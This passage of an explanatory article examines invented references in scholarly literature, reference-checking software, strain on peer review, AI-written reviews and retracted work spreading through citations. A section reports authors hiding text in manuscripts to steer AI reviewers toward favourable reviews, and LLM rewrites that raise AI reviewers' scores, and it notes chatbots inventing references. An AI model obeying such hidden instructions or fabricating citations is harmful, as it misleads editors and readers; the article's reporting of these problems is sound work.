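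Invented references are also connected with overproduction. Before 2023, last authors on affected arXiv papers, who are often the most senior, had 62% fewer publications than last authors on comparable papers. By 2025 the gap had largely closed, so the people most likely to cite non-existent works were publishing much more than before.

### What gets past moderators and editors

Zhao and colleagues examined 30,981 manuscripts that arXiv's moderators had rejected. By August 2025, 2.2% of the references in rejected manuscripts were invented, 4.5 times the rate in accepted ones. But arXiv accepts many more manuscripts than it rejects, and the team estimates that 78.8% of invented references got past moderation. The moderators do not systematically check reference lists, so they catch invented references mainly when they reject a manuscript for other reasons.

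Journals do not seem to remove many invented references. Zhao and colleagues traced 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with invented references to their published versions and found that 85.3% of those references were still there. The top tenth of journals by impact had clearly lower rates of invented references and the bottom tenth clearly higher ones, but there was no consistent trend in between.

Naddaf and Quill worked with Grounded AI, which sells reference-checking software. They sampled more than 4,000 articles, book chapters and conference papers from all fields, published in 2025 by Elsevier, Sage, Springer Nature, Taylor & Francis and Wiley. The company's software ranked them by risk, and *Nature*'s reporters checked the 100 most suspicious by hand. In 65 of these, at least one reference seemed to be to a publication that does not exist. In another 22, the suspicious references were real,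 and the reporters could not determine whether those in the remaining 13 were.

If the sample's rate of 65 in 4,000 held for all of the roughly 7 million scholarly publications of 2025, more than 110,000 of them would contain an invalid reference. The estimate is rough because the sample had equal numbers from five large publishers. It is more likely too low than too high, because the reporters did not check the other 3,900 or so by hand and smaller publishers have less money for checking.

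Joe Shockman, who runs Grounded AI, says its software flags about ten times as many problem references in submissions as in published work, which suggests that publishers catch most of them. This is compatible with Zhao's 85.3%, because Zhao and colleagues followed only preprints that a journal eventually published. Editors may reject many manuscripts with invented references and still rarely correct the reference lists of those they accept.

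Reviewers at leading computing conferences also miss invented references. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) analysed 100 of them in 53 papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025, an AI conference. Three to five experts had reviewed each paper. Two-thirds of the references were completely made up, and about a quarter had some false details.

| Source | Papers | Share with an invented reference |
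|---|---|---|
| Badalova and Mayr, on Topaz's audit | Biomedical, 2025 | 0.22% |
| Badalova and Mayr, on Topaz's audit | Biomedical, early 2026 | 0.36% |
| Ansari | Accepted by NeurIPS 2025 | about 1% |
| Naddaf and Quill | All fields, five publishers, 2025 | at least 1.6% |
| Naddaf and Quill, on another study | Three computer science conferences, 2025 | 2.6% |

Some of the variation is real, since computer scientists use AI heavily, but some comes from how thoroughly each team looked. Search errors can even account for most of the fake references a study reports. The first version of *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) reported that 17% of the references in 50 survey papers about language models were fake. When the study was redone from the papers' source files, the rate fell to about 0.14%, because the original software had extracted and classified the citations wrongly.

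The harm an invented reference does depends on its role. Mohammad Hosseini and David Resnik, who study research ethics, argue that it amounts to fabricated data when it directly supports a paper's findings, as it can in a literature review. Cabanac is stricter and compares any paper with invented references to "a plane flying with inexistent bolts". That seems too harsh for the dental paper, which could do without the reference. Still, an invented reference shows that the authors left at least one source unchecked, which is a good reason to check the others. Few publishers seem to have acted on Topaz's findings. He told ThePrint that 98.4% of the papers his team flagged remained uncorrected.

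### BibCheck, the CNRS's reference checker

Checking every reference by hand takes a long time, and software can do only part of the work. Badalova and Mayr tested five tools on 104 references from three documents, 71 of them sound and 33 faulty. RefChecker caught 32 of the faulty references but also flagged 36 sound ones. HalluCiteChecker flagged the fewest sound references, 20, but missed 15 faulty ones. HalRef flagged 53 of the 71 sound references. The tools often misread references in PDF files or could not find real works in their databases.

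The test was small, but false alarms are a serious problem when invented references are rare. At Zhao's rate for PubMed Central, 27 of 10,000 references would be invented. A tool with HalluCiteChecker's false-alarm rate would wrongly flag about 2,800 of the real ones. An author can check a dozen false alarms in one bibliography, but a large publisher would need staff to go through them.

The test did not include BibCheck, the CNRS's tool. BibCheck is part of TDM Factory, a website where researchers can run Inist's text and data mining programs with little preparation and receive the results by email. The Problematic Paper Screener's *Frequently Asked Questions* list BibCheck among the Screener's users in an entry dated December 2024.

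Suppose the hospital team checks its bibliography before submitting its article on sleep. BibCheck takes each reference and looks for it in Crossref, the publishers' registry. If the work is there, BibCheck consults Cabanac's Problematic Paper Screener to see whether it has been retracted. If the work is missing, BibCheck estimates whether AI made up the reference. Anki and Gaillard list four possible results:

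- **found**: the work is in Crossref and is valid.
- **retracted**: the work is in Crossref, but the Screener lists it as retracted.
- **not_found**: the work is not in Crossref, but the reference does not look AI-generated.
- **to_be_verified**: the work is not in Crossref, and the reference looks AI-generated.

The team should then remove or justify any retracted work and search by hand for the references that BibCheck could not find. Anki and Gaillard do not explain how BibCheck recognises an AI-generated reference or give an error rate for it. The best invented references look just like real ones, so some will probably end up under "not_found", along with genuine books, theses and conference papers that Crossref lacks. Anki and Gaillard also tried BibCheck on the paper that introduced BERT, which is hard to check against Crossref because it cites many conference papers and gives no DOIs.

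References that mix real and false details may be even harder to catch. Inist-CNRS's *biblio-ref*, a service that appears to do the checking behind BibCheck, looks for a DOI in the reference and validates the reference if it finds one. In Inist-CNRS's tests for the first version, "Please see" followed by a valid DOI counts as "found", even without a title or author. If BibCheck still works this way, a chatbot's reference with an invented title and a real DOI would pass. Comparing the title and authors with the Crossref record would catch this.

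BibCheck, which Inist intends as a preventive tool, also depends on authors choosing to use it. Those who do are probably more careful than those who paste in a chatbot's references unread. A check at submission would reach both groups. Magron (2026) reports in *Episciences Adopts Problematic Paper Screener as a Tool for Verifying Bibliographic References* that Episciences, a French platform that hosts journals, adopted the Screener for this purpose in mid-2026. The Screener covers more than a million problematic works, all of which exist, so it can catch a retracted reference but not an invented one.

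BibCheck cannot determine whether a real work supports the statement that cites it. If the hospital team writes that a high-fibre diet improves sleep and cites a real trial of sleeping pills, BibCheck will return "found". Zhao and colleagues consider such miscitations more common than invented references and harder to detect, because someone has to read the cited work and compare it with the claim.

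## How peer review copes with more papers and with AI reviewers

Journals rely on volunteer reviewers for that kind of close reading. If the number of manuscripts grows faster than the time researchers will spend reviewing, papers wait longer or get less attention.

### The demand for reviews

The number of reviews that journals need depends on four quantities:

reviews needed = papers × submissions per paper × share sent to review × reviews each

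Elsevier gave the CNRS meeting in 2025 a rate of 2.6 rejections before each acceptance. At that rate, 1,000 papers that journals eventually publish go through 3,600 submissions. If editors sent half of those submissions to two reviewers each, the papers would need 3,600 reviews, or 3.6 per paper.

The estimate depends heavily on the assumption that editors send half of submissions out for review. Each paper would need 7.2 reviews if they sent out every submission, and two if every journal except the last rejected it without review. The formula also omits second reviews of revised papers and reviews of manuscripts that are never published, so the real demand is higher.

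Five million articles a year, at 3.6 reviews each, would need 18 million reviews, or 90 million hours if each review takes five hours. Yamir Moreno, who edits the *Journal of Complex Networks*, cites an estimate that researchers spent more than 100 million hours reviewing in 2020 (Moreno (2026), in *Peer Review at Capacity*). Both figures are rough, but they are of the same order of magnitude.

Suppose 1,200 researchers write the 3,600 reviews, three each per year, and the number of papers doubles while the number of reviewers stays the same.

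| Case | Papers | Reviews needed | Reviews per reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,000 | 3,600 | 3 |
| Papers double | 2,000 | 7,200 | 6 |
| Papers double, and editors send out a third of submissions instead of half | 2,000 | 4,800 | 4 |
| Papers double, and each paper keeps its two reviews when it moves to another journal | 2,000 | 4,000 | 3.3 |

If reviewers refuse to do more than three reviews a year and editors change nothing, the backlog after one year equals a full year's work. Editors can reduce it by rejecting more manuscripts without review, but only up to a point. At two reviews per manuscript, 3,600 reviews cover 1,800 manuscripts, but there are 2,000 papers to publish. Even if reviewers approved every manuscript they saw, 200 papers would have to stay unpublished, wait, or appear with fewer than two reviews.

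The last row shows a version of Moreno's proposal to pass a rejected paper's reviews on to the next journal. These reviews usually disappear, so the next journal's reviewers repeat much of the work. If they were passed on, twice as many papers would need only 11% more reviews than before. This is the best case, because a new editor may distrust the old reviews, and Moreno would leave editors free to ask for new ones.

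### Editors reject more papers without review

Many journals receive manuscripts through ScholarOne, a system owned by Silverchair. Its general manager, Dahl (2026), reports in *Is Growth Always Good News?* that submissions in the first quarter of 2026 were 33% higher than a year earlier. But one quarter can be a poor guide to a whole year. Dahl gives growth of 17% for 2025, apparently also for the first quarter, while *The Pressure Point* (Hansen, 2026) reports 3.86 million submissions for all of 2025, only 7% more than in 2024.

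Editors have responded mainly with desk rejections (rejections without outside review). They desk-rejected 1.69 papers for every one they accepted in 2022, and 2.49 in 2025. Over the same period, desk rejections grew by 72% and all decisions on submissions by 43%. This means acceptances grew by only about 17%, so editors probably rejected most of the additional manuscripts before a reviewer saw them.

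Submissions to the journal Cyberpsychology rose by 55% to 780 in 2025, according to its *Decisions and Reviews Statistics for 2025* (2026). The editors desk-rejected 87% of them and sent 100 out for review, 8% more than in 2024. The average wait for a decision with reviews fell from 175 days to 139. The editors took on the extra work, and their average time for a first decision rose from 11 days to 13. They rejected 9% of the year's submissions over invented references, although they only began tracking these in the summer. In 2026 the journal recruited two more editors and closed to new submissions for the summer.

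Desk rejection saves time only if editors can spot a weak paper quickly, which AI may be making harder. Anna Wexler, a medical ethicist at the University of Pennsylvania who edits a bioethics journal, said in November 2026 that AI gives articles a "gloss" but that the underlying argument "isn't quite there" (Marketplace's *Academic journals are flooded with AI submissions* (2026)). An editor has to follow the argument to find that weakness. Editors at *Organization Science* still seem able to spot weak papers quickly, even though submissions there have risen by 42% since ChatGPT appeared. The journal's *More Versus Better, Part III* reports that they overwhelmingly desk-reject AI-written papers.

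Small journals have less capacity to screen papers. Elsevier expanded its research integrity team from two people in 2023 to 120 by late 2025, while many small journals depend on part-time or volunteer editors. Dahl found that submissions grew by 81% at journals that had received fewer than 15 in the first quarter of 2025, compared with 20% at those that had received more than 1,500. The contrast is less dramatic than it looks, because a rise from 14 manuscripts to 25 is only 11 more to read, and some journals in the smallest group may have had an unusually quiet quarter in 2025.

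### Finding willing reviewers

Editors also have to invite more people to find each reviewer. Researchers accepted 43% of review invitations sent through ScholarOne in 2018 but only 22% in 2024, according to NISO's *New Report Highlights Trends and Challenges in Peer Review* (2026), a summary of Silverchair's research. American Nurse's *The Writing Mind* gives the same change as a rise from 2.3 to 4.5 invitations for each reviewer who accepted.

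Editors also lose time waiting for people who decline or never answer. Silverchair reports a combined wait of 407 days for every 100 invitations, or about five days for each failed invitation. An editor who needs two reviewers and asks one person at a time would therefore lose about five weeks, though asking several at once shortens the delay. At *Cyberpsychology*, 58% of the people invited in 2025 did not reply and another 29% declined. Some who accepted never delivered a review, so the journal sent roughly eight requests for every review it received.

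ScholarOne's pool of reviewers has grown by 54% since 2018, and the number of invitations has more than doubled. But the acceptance rate has roughly halved. If invitations had exactly doubled, reviewers would have agreed to only about 2% more reviews, shared among 54% more people. Editors are sending far more invitations for few additional reviews.

Editors struggle to find reviewers partly because researchers are reluctant to review. Silverchair argues that editors also ask the wrong people, because they rely on searching for strangers when the people they already know are the most likely to accept. NISO notes that researchers in East and Southeast Asia accept invitations to review more often than those in the United States, Britain and Western Europe.

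Moreno, too, sees the poor distribution of reviewing work as a bigger problem than an absolute shortage of reviewers. A 2016 study he cites found that biomedicine might have had more reviewing capacity than it needed, but that 20% of researchers wrote between 69% and 94% of the reviews. Editors keep returning to the same dependable people, who then decline more often. Spreading the work is difficult when a paper requires unusual expertise. One submission to his journal may combine network theory, statistical physics and computer science, and no single reviewer can judge all of it.

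Conference organisers can increase the number of reviewers quickly. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) received nearly 29,000 papers for its 2026 conference, about twice as many as the year before, but it tripled its programme committee to 28,000 people (Verma (2026), in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?*). The number of papers per member fell by about a third. The committee was probably less experienced, since at least two-thirds of its members cannot have served on the previous year's committee.

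Some journals are already turning papers away because they lack reviewers. In December 2026 the researcher Stephen Turner published a rejection letter in which a journal said that "our current reviewing capacity has not been able to keep pace" with submissions (Turner (2026), in *Manuscript rejected for lack of reviewers*). Turner had reviewed 13 manuscripts for another journal in six months. His letter is direct evidence of overload at only one journal, and broader evidence is less alarming. Silverchair concludes in its report that peer review is "under accumulating strain, but working", though one of its four scenarios for the future is a "selective collapse" among lower-tier and high-volume journals. Silverchair sells software to publishers, so it has an interest in how they see the problem. But Moreno, an editor, also does not think peer review has collapsed, though he believes parts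 of it are close to their limits.

Moreno worries more that reviews will become shallow. Reviewers under pressure may comment on a paper's presentation and miss a faulty assumption. Journals can measure delays much more easily than shallow reviewing.

### Reviews written by AI

A reviewer short of time can ask a chatbot to write the review. Haubrock (2026), in *Who should still peer-review, for whom, and with what tools?*, describes researchers who accept invitations to review and then rely heavily on AI, because it saves time and extra reviews look good on their public profiles. Giving reviewers credit is a popular reform, but crediting them for the number of reviews also rewards this behaviour.

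In Silverchair's survey, 53% of reviewers said they used AI for reviewing, which could mean anything from checking grammar to delegating the whole review. The best evidence about delegation comes from ICLR, a machine learning conference that publishes its reviews. *Detecting AI-Generated Content in Academic Peer Reviews* trained a detector on reviews from 2021, before ChatGPT, and found that the share of reviews classed as AI-generated rose every year from 2022 to 2025.

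Pangram Labs ran its detector, EditLens, on all 75,800 reviews for ICLR 2026 and labelled 15,899 of them, or 21%, as fully AI-generated. Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) use these labels in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*. But *Sem-Detect* (2026), which presents a rival detector, compares the two detectors on the reviews of about 600 papers and shows how much the share labelled as AI-generated depends on the method.

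| Reviews of about 600 ICLR 2026 papers | EditLens | Sem-Detect |
|---|---|---|
| AI-generated | 24% | 5% |
| Human-written, refined with AI | 32% | 61% |
| Human | 44% | 34% |

Nobody knows the true labels, so the comparison can't show which detector is better. More than half of the reviews involved some AI, according to both detectors. Their results differ mainly on whether a person formed the opinions first, which matters most for the quality of a review.

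The share is lower at *Organization Science*, whose AI task force found some AI involvement in over 30% of reviews. Machine learning researchers probably use these tools more than management scholars do.

AI reviews may also change which papers get accepted. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (2026) cites research by Giuseppe Russo Latona and colleagues, who found that AI-assisted reviews raised papers' scores and acceptance rates. An author whose reviewer used a chatbot then has an advantage unrelated to the paper itself.

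### What conferences allow

The big AI conferences have not agreed on whether reviewers may use language models. ICLR 2026 let reviewers use them to write reviews, while NeurIPS 2025 prohibited them for the core reviewing tasks. ICML offered two policies in 2026, one that let reviewers use a language model to understand the paper and polish the review, and one that banned any use.

ICML then checked whether reviewers followed the stricter policy, using watermarked PDFs that helped reveal language model use. It flagged about 1% of all reviews as violations by people who had explicitly agreed to the ban. As a result, it rejected 497 papers, around 2% of submissions, presumably the offending reviewers' own.

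Baumann and colleagues call such a policy impossible to enforce. The 497 rejections show that organisers can enforce it against some people, but a reviewer who knows about the watermark can probably avoid detection, so the 1% is a minimum.

Most journals give reviewers no guidance on AI, according to NISO. Some also hesitate to act when authors use it. In *Editors Should Reject Bad AI-Written Academic Articles Because They're Bad* (2026), Kevin Munger, an editor and reviewer, reports receiving three review requests in two months for papers he judged to be largely or substantially AI-generated, with missing or incomplete declarations of AI use. He told the editors, who replied that they would do nothing. He inferred the AI use from the style, so he could be wrong about any one paper, but the editors could have asked the authors for an explanation without settling that.

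### Trials of AI assistance

AI can also comment on human-written reviews. Thakkar and colleagues tested this at ICLR 2025 in a randomised trial covering more than 20,000 reviews. An AI agent gave reviewers feedback, which they were free to ignore, and 27% of those who received it updated their reviews.

This suggests that a substantial minority of reviewers found the feedback worth acting on, although their updated reviews were not necessarily better. The arrangement also does little to ease the reviewer shortage, because a person still has to read the paper and write the review, then spend extra time considering the feedback.

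The AAAI's 2026 conference went further and piloted a complete AI review alongside the human ones, as Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*. In a large survey, participants preferred the AI reviews on six of nine criteria, including finding technical errors and raising points nobody had considered. They also thought the AI reviews were more likely to dwell on minor issues and make technical errors, and they regarded the two kinds of review as complementary. However, the survey measured opinions, and an author may like a thorough-looking review without knowing whether it is right.

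Two conferences designed stronger tests for 2026. NeurIPS randomly assigns volunteer reviewers to work without AI, with a language model they can use freely, or with a more structured form of AI help. Senior committee members then judge the reviews without knowing which group wrote them. EMNLP, a conference on language technology, shows authors an AI review only after they have replied to the human reviewers, so the AI review cannot affect the decision. It then asks the authors how accurate and relevant the AI review was. The NeurIPS design is more informative about review quality because it uses random assignment and blind judging.

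### How AI reviewers fail

Human reviewers often disagree about which papers to accept. In a 2021 NeurIPS experiment, about half of the accepted papers would have received a different decision from different reviewers. An AI reviewer that was more consistent might seem like an improvement.

Baumann and colleagues argue that this steadiness is a weakness. They had AI agents review 60 ICLR papers and measured how similar the reviews were in wording and content, on a scale where 1 means identical. AI reviews of the same paper had an average similarity of 0.88, compared with 0.81 for the conference's own reviews. The agents also reused phrases across papers. One phrase appeared in Claude's reviews of 21.7% of the papers, while the most common phrases in the conference's reviews appeared for fewer than 1%.

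The difference was much smaller among the actual ICLR 2026 reviews, where the average similarity between reviews of different papers was 0.486 for those labelled AI-generated and 0.467 for the rest. Part of that gap may come from a shared writing style, which would do little harm.

Shared blind spots would matter more if one model wrote several reviews of the same paper. Suppose each of three human reviewers has a 40% chance of missing a certain flaw, and their mistakes are independent. All three will miss it about 6% of the time. If a model with the same 40% chance writes all three reviews and tends to miss the same things each time, the chance that all three miss the flaw stays close to 40%. Human reviewers in a field also share some blind spots, because they have similar training and follow the same trends, but their mistakes are probably more independent than those in repeated reviews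 by one model.

The agents also gave higher scores than the conference's reviewers. On a ten-point scale, GPT averaged 7.3 and Claude 6.1, compared with 4.3 for the reviewers. In the actual reviews, human scores predicted the final decision better than AI scores. Given one accepted and one rejected paper, the average human score was higher for the accepted paper 82% of the time, compared with 71% for the average AI score. This comparison somewhat favours the humans because ICLR papers had about four reviews each, most of them not AI-generated, so the human average usually combined more opinions.

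Authors can also mislead AI reviewers, as Ananya (2026) reported in a Science News article, *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool*. Baumann and colleagues had language models rewrite the 60 papers automatically, with no new experiments. This cost about $0.25 per paper and raised the AI reviewers' scores by an average of 0.45 points. Most of the changes were stylistic, and most of the more substantial ones were inventions, such as interpretations that the results did not support.

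An increase of 0.45 points could get a borderline paper accepted, but not a terrible one. Using AI to raise scores this way is also hard to prohibit, because conferences let authors use it to improve their writing. A clearer paper may deserve a slightly higher score, but invented interpretations should lower it, and the AI reviewers didn't penalise them enough.

### Hidden instructions in manuscripts

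Some authors have tried to manipulate AI reviewers more directly. In July 2025, FirstPrinciples' *Peer review in the age of AI* described arXiv preprints in which researchers had hidden text asking AI reviewers for a favourable review. A human reader would not notice the text, but a language model could treat it as an instruction. The CNRS warned of this practice in September 2026.

Information for Practice's *AI-enabled cheating points to ‘Untenable’ peer review system* makes clear that the trick has no effect on a reviewer who reads the paper and forms an opinion. It works when reviewers skim the paper and let a model supply the substance of the review. The author is still cheating, but the attempt can succeed only because the reviewer has neglected the job.

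Most conferences now forbid hidden instructions and reject papers in which they find them. ICML's 2026 call for papers allowed authors to use language models for writing and research but warned that hidden instructions could lead to rejection. This rule is easier to enforce than a ban on AI writing because software can search a file for text that readers cannot see. It does not cover changes to the visible text, such as the rewriting that Baumann and colleagues tested.

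### Whether AI can relieve the shortage

Larivière told the CNRS meeting in 2025 that AI will not solve peer review's problem, because the problem comes from overproduction. If the number of papers keeps rising, reviewers will soon spend any time they save on the additional papers.

In the *Management Science* paper *Fighting Fire with Fire*, Bhargava, Loupos and colleagues start from much the same facts and argue for AI-assisted review. Submissions are growing, the pool of reviewers is largely fixed, and AI helps scholars write papers faster. In their view, journals cannot keep AI out of reviewing, so it is better to decide how to use it.

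How long AI could help depends on how fast the demand for reviews grows. If AI cut the time per review by a third without making reviews worse, reviewers could produce 50% more reviews in the same hours. If demand grew by 33% a year, like ScholarOne's submissions in early 2026, it would catch up in about 17 months. At 7% a year, the growth in submissions for 2025 as a whole, it would take six years. Larivière's objection is therefore strong if the recent surge continues, but much weaker otherwise. Desk rejection would make the gain last longer, because it keeps the demand for reviews growing more slowly than submissions.

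People on both sides would give AI the routine work. Moreno suggests using it to check references, find missing information and match papers with reviewers, while a person stays accountable for every judgment about the science. Baumann and colleagues would also allow it for tasks whose results people can quickly verify, but they warn that tools for finding errors in papers can have false positive rates as high as 35%. A reviewer who has to investigate many false alarms may save no time.

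The editor-in-chief of *Organization Science* thinks this approach is too cautious. In WashU's *Analysis reveals AI’s impact on research, journals* (2026), he argues that journals should design a new review process from scratch instead of adjusting the existing one. Reviewers seem wary of the most radical option, official AI-generated reviews. In a survey that Baumann and colleagues cite, 56% of ICLR 2025 reviewers did not support them.

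Jalal Fadili, who heads the CNRS's AISSAI centre for AI and science, said in November 2026 that peer review is at breaking point and that reviewers are using language models for help. According to LaLIST's *L’évaluation de la recherche par les pairs* (2026), he sees a dilemma between sovereignty and performance as AI tools become more tempting. The most capable commercial models mostly belong to foreign companies, and a reviewer who uploads a manuscript to one sends unpublished research outside the institution's control. A model run by the CNRS would avoid this but might write worse reviews. Each reviewer makes this choice alone when journals give no guidance.

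## How retracted work spreads through citations

When reviewers miss a fraudulent paper, honest researchers may cite it for years before the publisher retracts it. Guillaume Cabanac compares knowledge to a brick wall, mainly to describe the papers that cite the fake one. In slides he showed at a CNRS meeting in November 2023, the wall builds up over time, so a fault near the bottom can have decades of work on top of it.

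Cabanac proposed chain retraction in *Nature* in 2024. When a publisher retracts an article, someone checks how each paper that cites it uses it, and corrects or retracts those that no longer hold up. The papers that cite those may then need checking too. Cabanac spoke to the CNRS of re-evaluating the citing articles, so one retraction would not automatically trigger the next, and many of the citing articles would stand.

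He is concerned partly about people who have not started their research yet. In Times Higher Education's *‘Retract papers based on flawed citations,’ urges integrity tsar* (2026), he describes a doctoral student who bases a project on a flawed study and spends three or four years on something that cannot work.

### The Feet of Clay detector

In 2024, Cabanac launched Feet of Clay, a program in his Problematic Paper Screener that finds papers citing retracted work. He named it after the biblical statue that stood on a weak base.

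Feet of Clay searches papers' reference lists for articles that publishers have retracted, removed or withdrawn, and flags any paper that cites at least one. It gets its list of these articles from the Annulled Detector, another of the Screener's tools. According to *Comment éviter de citer des articles rétractés* (2024), a guide from OFIS, France's research integrity office, the detector compiles the list from publishers' websites, the Retraction Watch database held by Crossref, and the medical database PubMed. Researchers can look up a single paper by its title.

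The Problematic Paper Screener's *‘Feet of Clay’ Detector* page includes a request for users to check the flagged papers and post the real problems on PubPeer. This check is essential because the program compares reference lists and does not analyze the sentences that cite them. It cannot distinguish a history of fraud that cites ten retracted papers as examples from a chemistry paper that relies on their findings.

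The page's definition of a problem is also broad. It includes references with an expression of concern, which is a publisher's warning that an article may be unreliable, and references that the Screener's other detectors have flagged but no publisher has retracted. The text at the top fairly describes the listed papers as ones that "may be unreliable", but a caption further down calls them "likely to be unreliable", which is too strong for a paper with one bad reference among sixty.

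Pesquisa FAPESP's *Beware* reported in October 2024 that the program had found at least 1,700 papers with a high number of retracted references. In two of the worst cases, publishers had retracted 18 of the 30 works cited in a 2023 conference paper and 33 of the 51 cited in a 2012 paper by Ali Nazari. Nazari had written 32 of those 33 himself, and an Australian university later dismissed him after accusations of misconduct. The CNRS is worried about honest researchers being misled by someone else's fraud, and Nazari's paper is a poor example of that. "We are not accusing anybody of doing something wrong", Cabanac told *Nature* about the whole list.

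### What the CNRS's figures count

The CNRS compares up to 10,000 retractions in 2023 with 4.5 million articles published that year, or about 0.2%. Publishers often take years to retract an article, so many of the 10,000 had appeared before 2023. The percentage therefore doesn't measure the share of 2023's articles that were flawed, which nobody could have known by the end of that year.

The CNRS writes that chain retraction "could affect nearly 640,000 articles that cite at least one retracted article". It adds that this represents 6% of unreliable references across all 2023 publications. The first figure counts articles and the second is a share of references, so they cannot measure the same thing. If all 640,000 articles had appeared in 2023, they would be 14% of that year's output.

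The 6% probably comes from a single paper. One of Cabanac's 2023 slides shows a paper published that October with 29 retracted references out of 462, "soit 6 % de références non fiables" (that is, 6% unreliable references). The CNRS uses almost the same words but applies them to the whole year's literature. The 6% could also be a share of documents, although the CNRS wrote of references, because 640,000 is about 6% of 10.7 million, which is close to the number of documents of all kinds that publishers register with Crossref in a year.

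It is implausible that 6% of references across the whole literature cite retracted articles. The papers that Zhao and colleagues checked for invented references had about 44 references each. At that rate, 4.5 million articles would contain about 200 million references, and 6% of those is 12 million. Even if there were 60,000 retracted articles, they would have to receive an average of 200 citations each in one year, far more than most sound articles ever get.

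The CNRS gives no source for its figure of 640,000 articles. It is most likely a running total from Feet of Clay, covering papers from every year. If so, it was out of date when the CNRS published it in September 2026, because Cabanac had told Times Higher Education in February that the program had found 1.12 million papers citing about 12,000 annulled studies.

| Figure | What it most likely counts |
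|---|---|
| 10,000 | Articles retracted in 2023, whenever they were published |
| 640,000 | Papers from all years that cite a retracted article, in an older count |
| 6% | Retracted references in one paper from October 2023 |
| 1.12 million | Papers from all years that cite an annulled study, in February 2026 |

The 1.12 million papers listed as citing retracted work make up less than 1% of the 130 million that the Screener checks. A paper from 1995 joins the list in 2026 if a publisher retracts one of its references that year, so the rise from 640,000 to 1.12 million doesn't mean that researchers became more careless.

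The flagged papers cite relatively few of the studies that have been retracted. The 12,000 retracted studies they cite have on average at least 93 citing papers each, while the Retraction Watch database contained over 63,000 retractions in January 2026. Some authors account for many of the 12,000. Cabanac mentions Yoshitaka Fujii, a Japanese scientist with almost 200 retracted papers, whose work the flagged papers often cite.

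### Retractions since 2023

Retractions seem to have fallen after 2023. *2025 insights*, a report from RetractBASE, an open database run at Spain's national research council, lists 6,844 retraction notices for 2025. That is 18.5% fewer than the year before, which implies about 8,400 in 2024. The fall from the CNRS's figure of 10,000 for 2023 is less certain because the figures come from different databases. The 2025 count may also be incomplete, according to RetractBASE.

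The Retraction Watch database had passed 55,000 retractions by February 2025 (Retraction Watch, *Weekend reads*, 2025) and 63,000 by January 2026 (Retraction Watch, *Weekend reads*, 2026). By about May 2026, Retraction Watch gave the total as over 64,000. Staff also add older cases, so the increases don't measure how many articles publishers retracted in each period.

There is no full count of retractions for 2026 yet, but some journals are still retracting papers in bulk. Retraction Watch's *Elsevier journal retracts 100+ papers for authorship issues, editor conflicts of interest* (2026) reported that Elsevier's *Science of the Total Environment* had retracted 165 papers by September. Taylor & Francis's *Bioengineered* retracted 119 in October in an investigation of suspected paper mills and other problems, according to Retraction Watch's *Bioengineered retracts 119 more papers as investigation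 continues* (2026).

Annual retraction totals depend heavily on such clean-ups. *Nature* reported in December 2023 that journals owned by Hindawi had retracted more than 8,000 articles that year, about four-fifths of the total. Two of these journals still rank just behind *PLOS ONE* in RetractBASE, with 2,085 retracted articles together. In 2024, Springer Nature retracted 2,923 papers, about a third of that year's estimated total. In 2025, the Elsevier journal *Heliyon* issued 612 notices, compared with 24 the year before.

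Generative AI can explain very little of the 2023 peak in retractions, which came too soon after ChatGPT's release. AI's share of later retractions is unknown. RetractBASE reports that its category for computer-generated content, which is not among the three largest, grew by 210% in 2025, but it doesn't give the number of articles.

*Learning from Retractions to Drive Prevention Strategies*, a 2026 post by the publisher MDPI, sorts the 2025 retractions by their most serious fault. Compromised peer review and paper mills account for 43%, improper citations for 23%, and manipulated images or data for 15%. MDPI has an interest in how people see these problems, and its method could hide the role of AI because it counts an AI-written article under peer review if a dishonest editor accepted it. Some of the retractions for improper citations involved references that do not exist, which may be a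 sign of AI-generated text.

A retraction also requires someone to investigate. In *Science of the Total Environment*, most of the retracted papers had suspicious changes to their author lists or editors with conflicts of interest, and the retractions came after Web of Science had removed the journal from its index. Elsevier may have been dealing with years-old problems. McIntosh, Aquarius and Bishop (2025), who all investigate bad papers themselves, make this argument about retractions in general in *Does the glut of retractions mean science is in crisis?* They see the increase as a necessary "course correction" against dishonest authors.

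A publisher with no retractions may just not be looking for bad papers. For the same reason, the fall in retractions since 2023 is weak evidence of improvement. Even by low estimates, paper mills produce several times as many articles as publishers retract. The Feet of Clay detector mostly finds papers that cite articles already known to be problematic, so it misses many that cite undetected fakes.

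### When a conclusion depends on the retracted study

Suppose a trial of a sleeping pill reported that patients slept 36 minutes longer each night, but the author had invented the data and the journal has since retracted the article. The hospital team from the earlier examples had cited it in the introduction to its own paper as one of a dozen signs of growing interest in sleep. Deleting the reference would not change the team's measurements or conclusions.

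Another team had pooled the trial's result with those of five honest trials, which found gains of 0, 5, 5, 10 and 10 minutes. This calculation, called a meta-analysis, is usually part of a systematic review, which gathers all the studies on a question. Suppose all six trials were equally precise, each with a standard error (a measure of how much an estimate would vary by chance) of 10 minutes. The pooled estimate is then the plain average, and its standard error is 10 minutes divided by the square root of the number of trials.

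| Trials in the meta-analysis | Average gain | 95% confidence interval | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five honest trials and the invented one | 11 minutes | 3 to 19 minutes | Yes |
| Five honest trials | 6 minutes | −3 to 15 minutes | No |
| Twenty honest trials and the invented one | 7 minutes | 3 to 12 minutes | Yes |
| Twenty honest trials | 6 minutes | 2 to 10 minutes | Yes |

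In a meta-analysis with five honest trials, the retraction changes the conclusion from "the pill works" to "we cannot tell", but in one with 20 honest trials that also average 6 minutes, the retraction hardly matters. Feet of Clay would flag both meta-analyses and the hospital team's paper in the same way.

Some papers fall in between. A laboratory may have taken the dose for its own experiment from the invented trial. Its measurements are real, but it may have tested the wrong dose. Someone who knows the subject has to read the methods section to find this out.

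Graña Possamai, Cabanac and colleagues did the same kind of recalculation on real reviews in a 2025 study in *JAMA Internal Medicine*. According to CRESS, the French research centre whose methods team led the work, they found 50 systematic reviews in 25 leading general medical journals that included at least one retracted study in their analysis. They recalculated 166 meta-analyses without the retracted studies.

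In 96% of the recalculations, the new estimate stayed within the original confidence interval. The conclusion can still change in such cases, as it did in the example above, where the new estimate of 6 minutes is within the original interval of 3 to 19. Statistical significance changed in 11% of the real meta-analyses, and the size of the effect changed by at least half in 19%.

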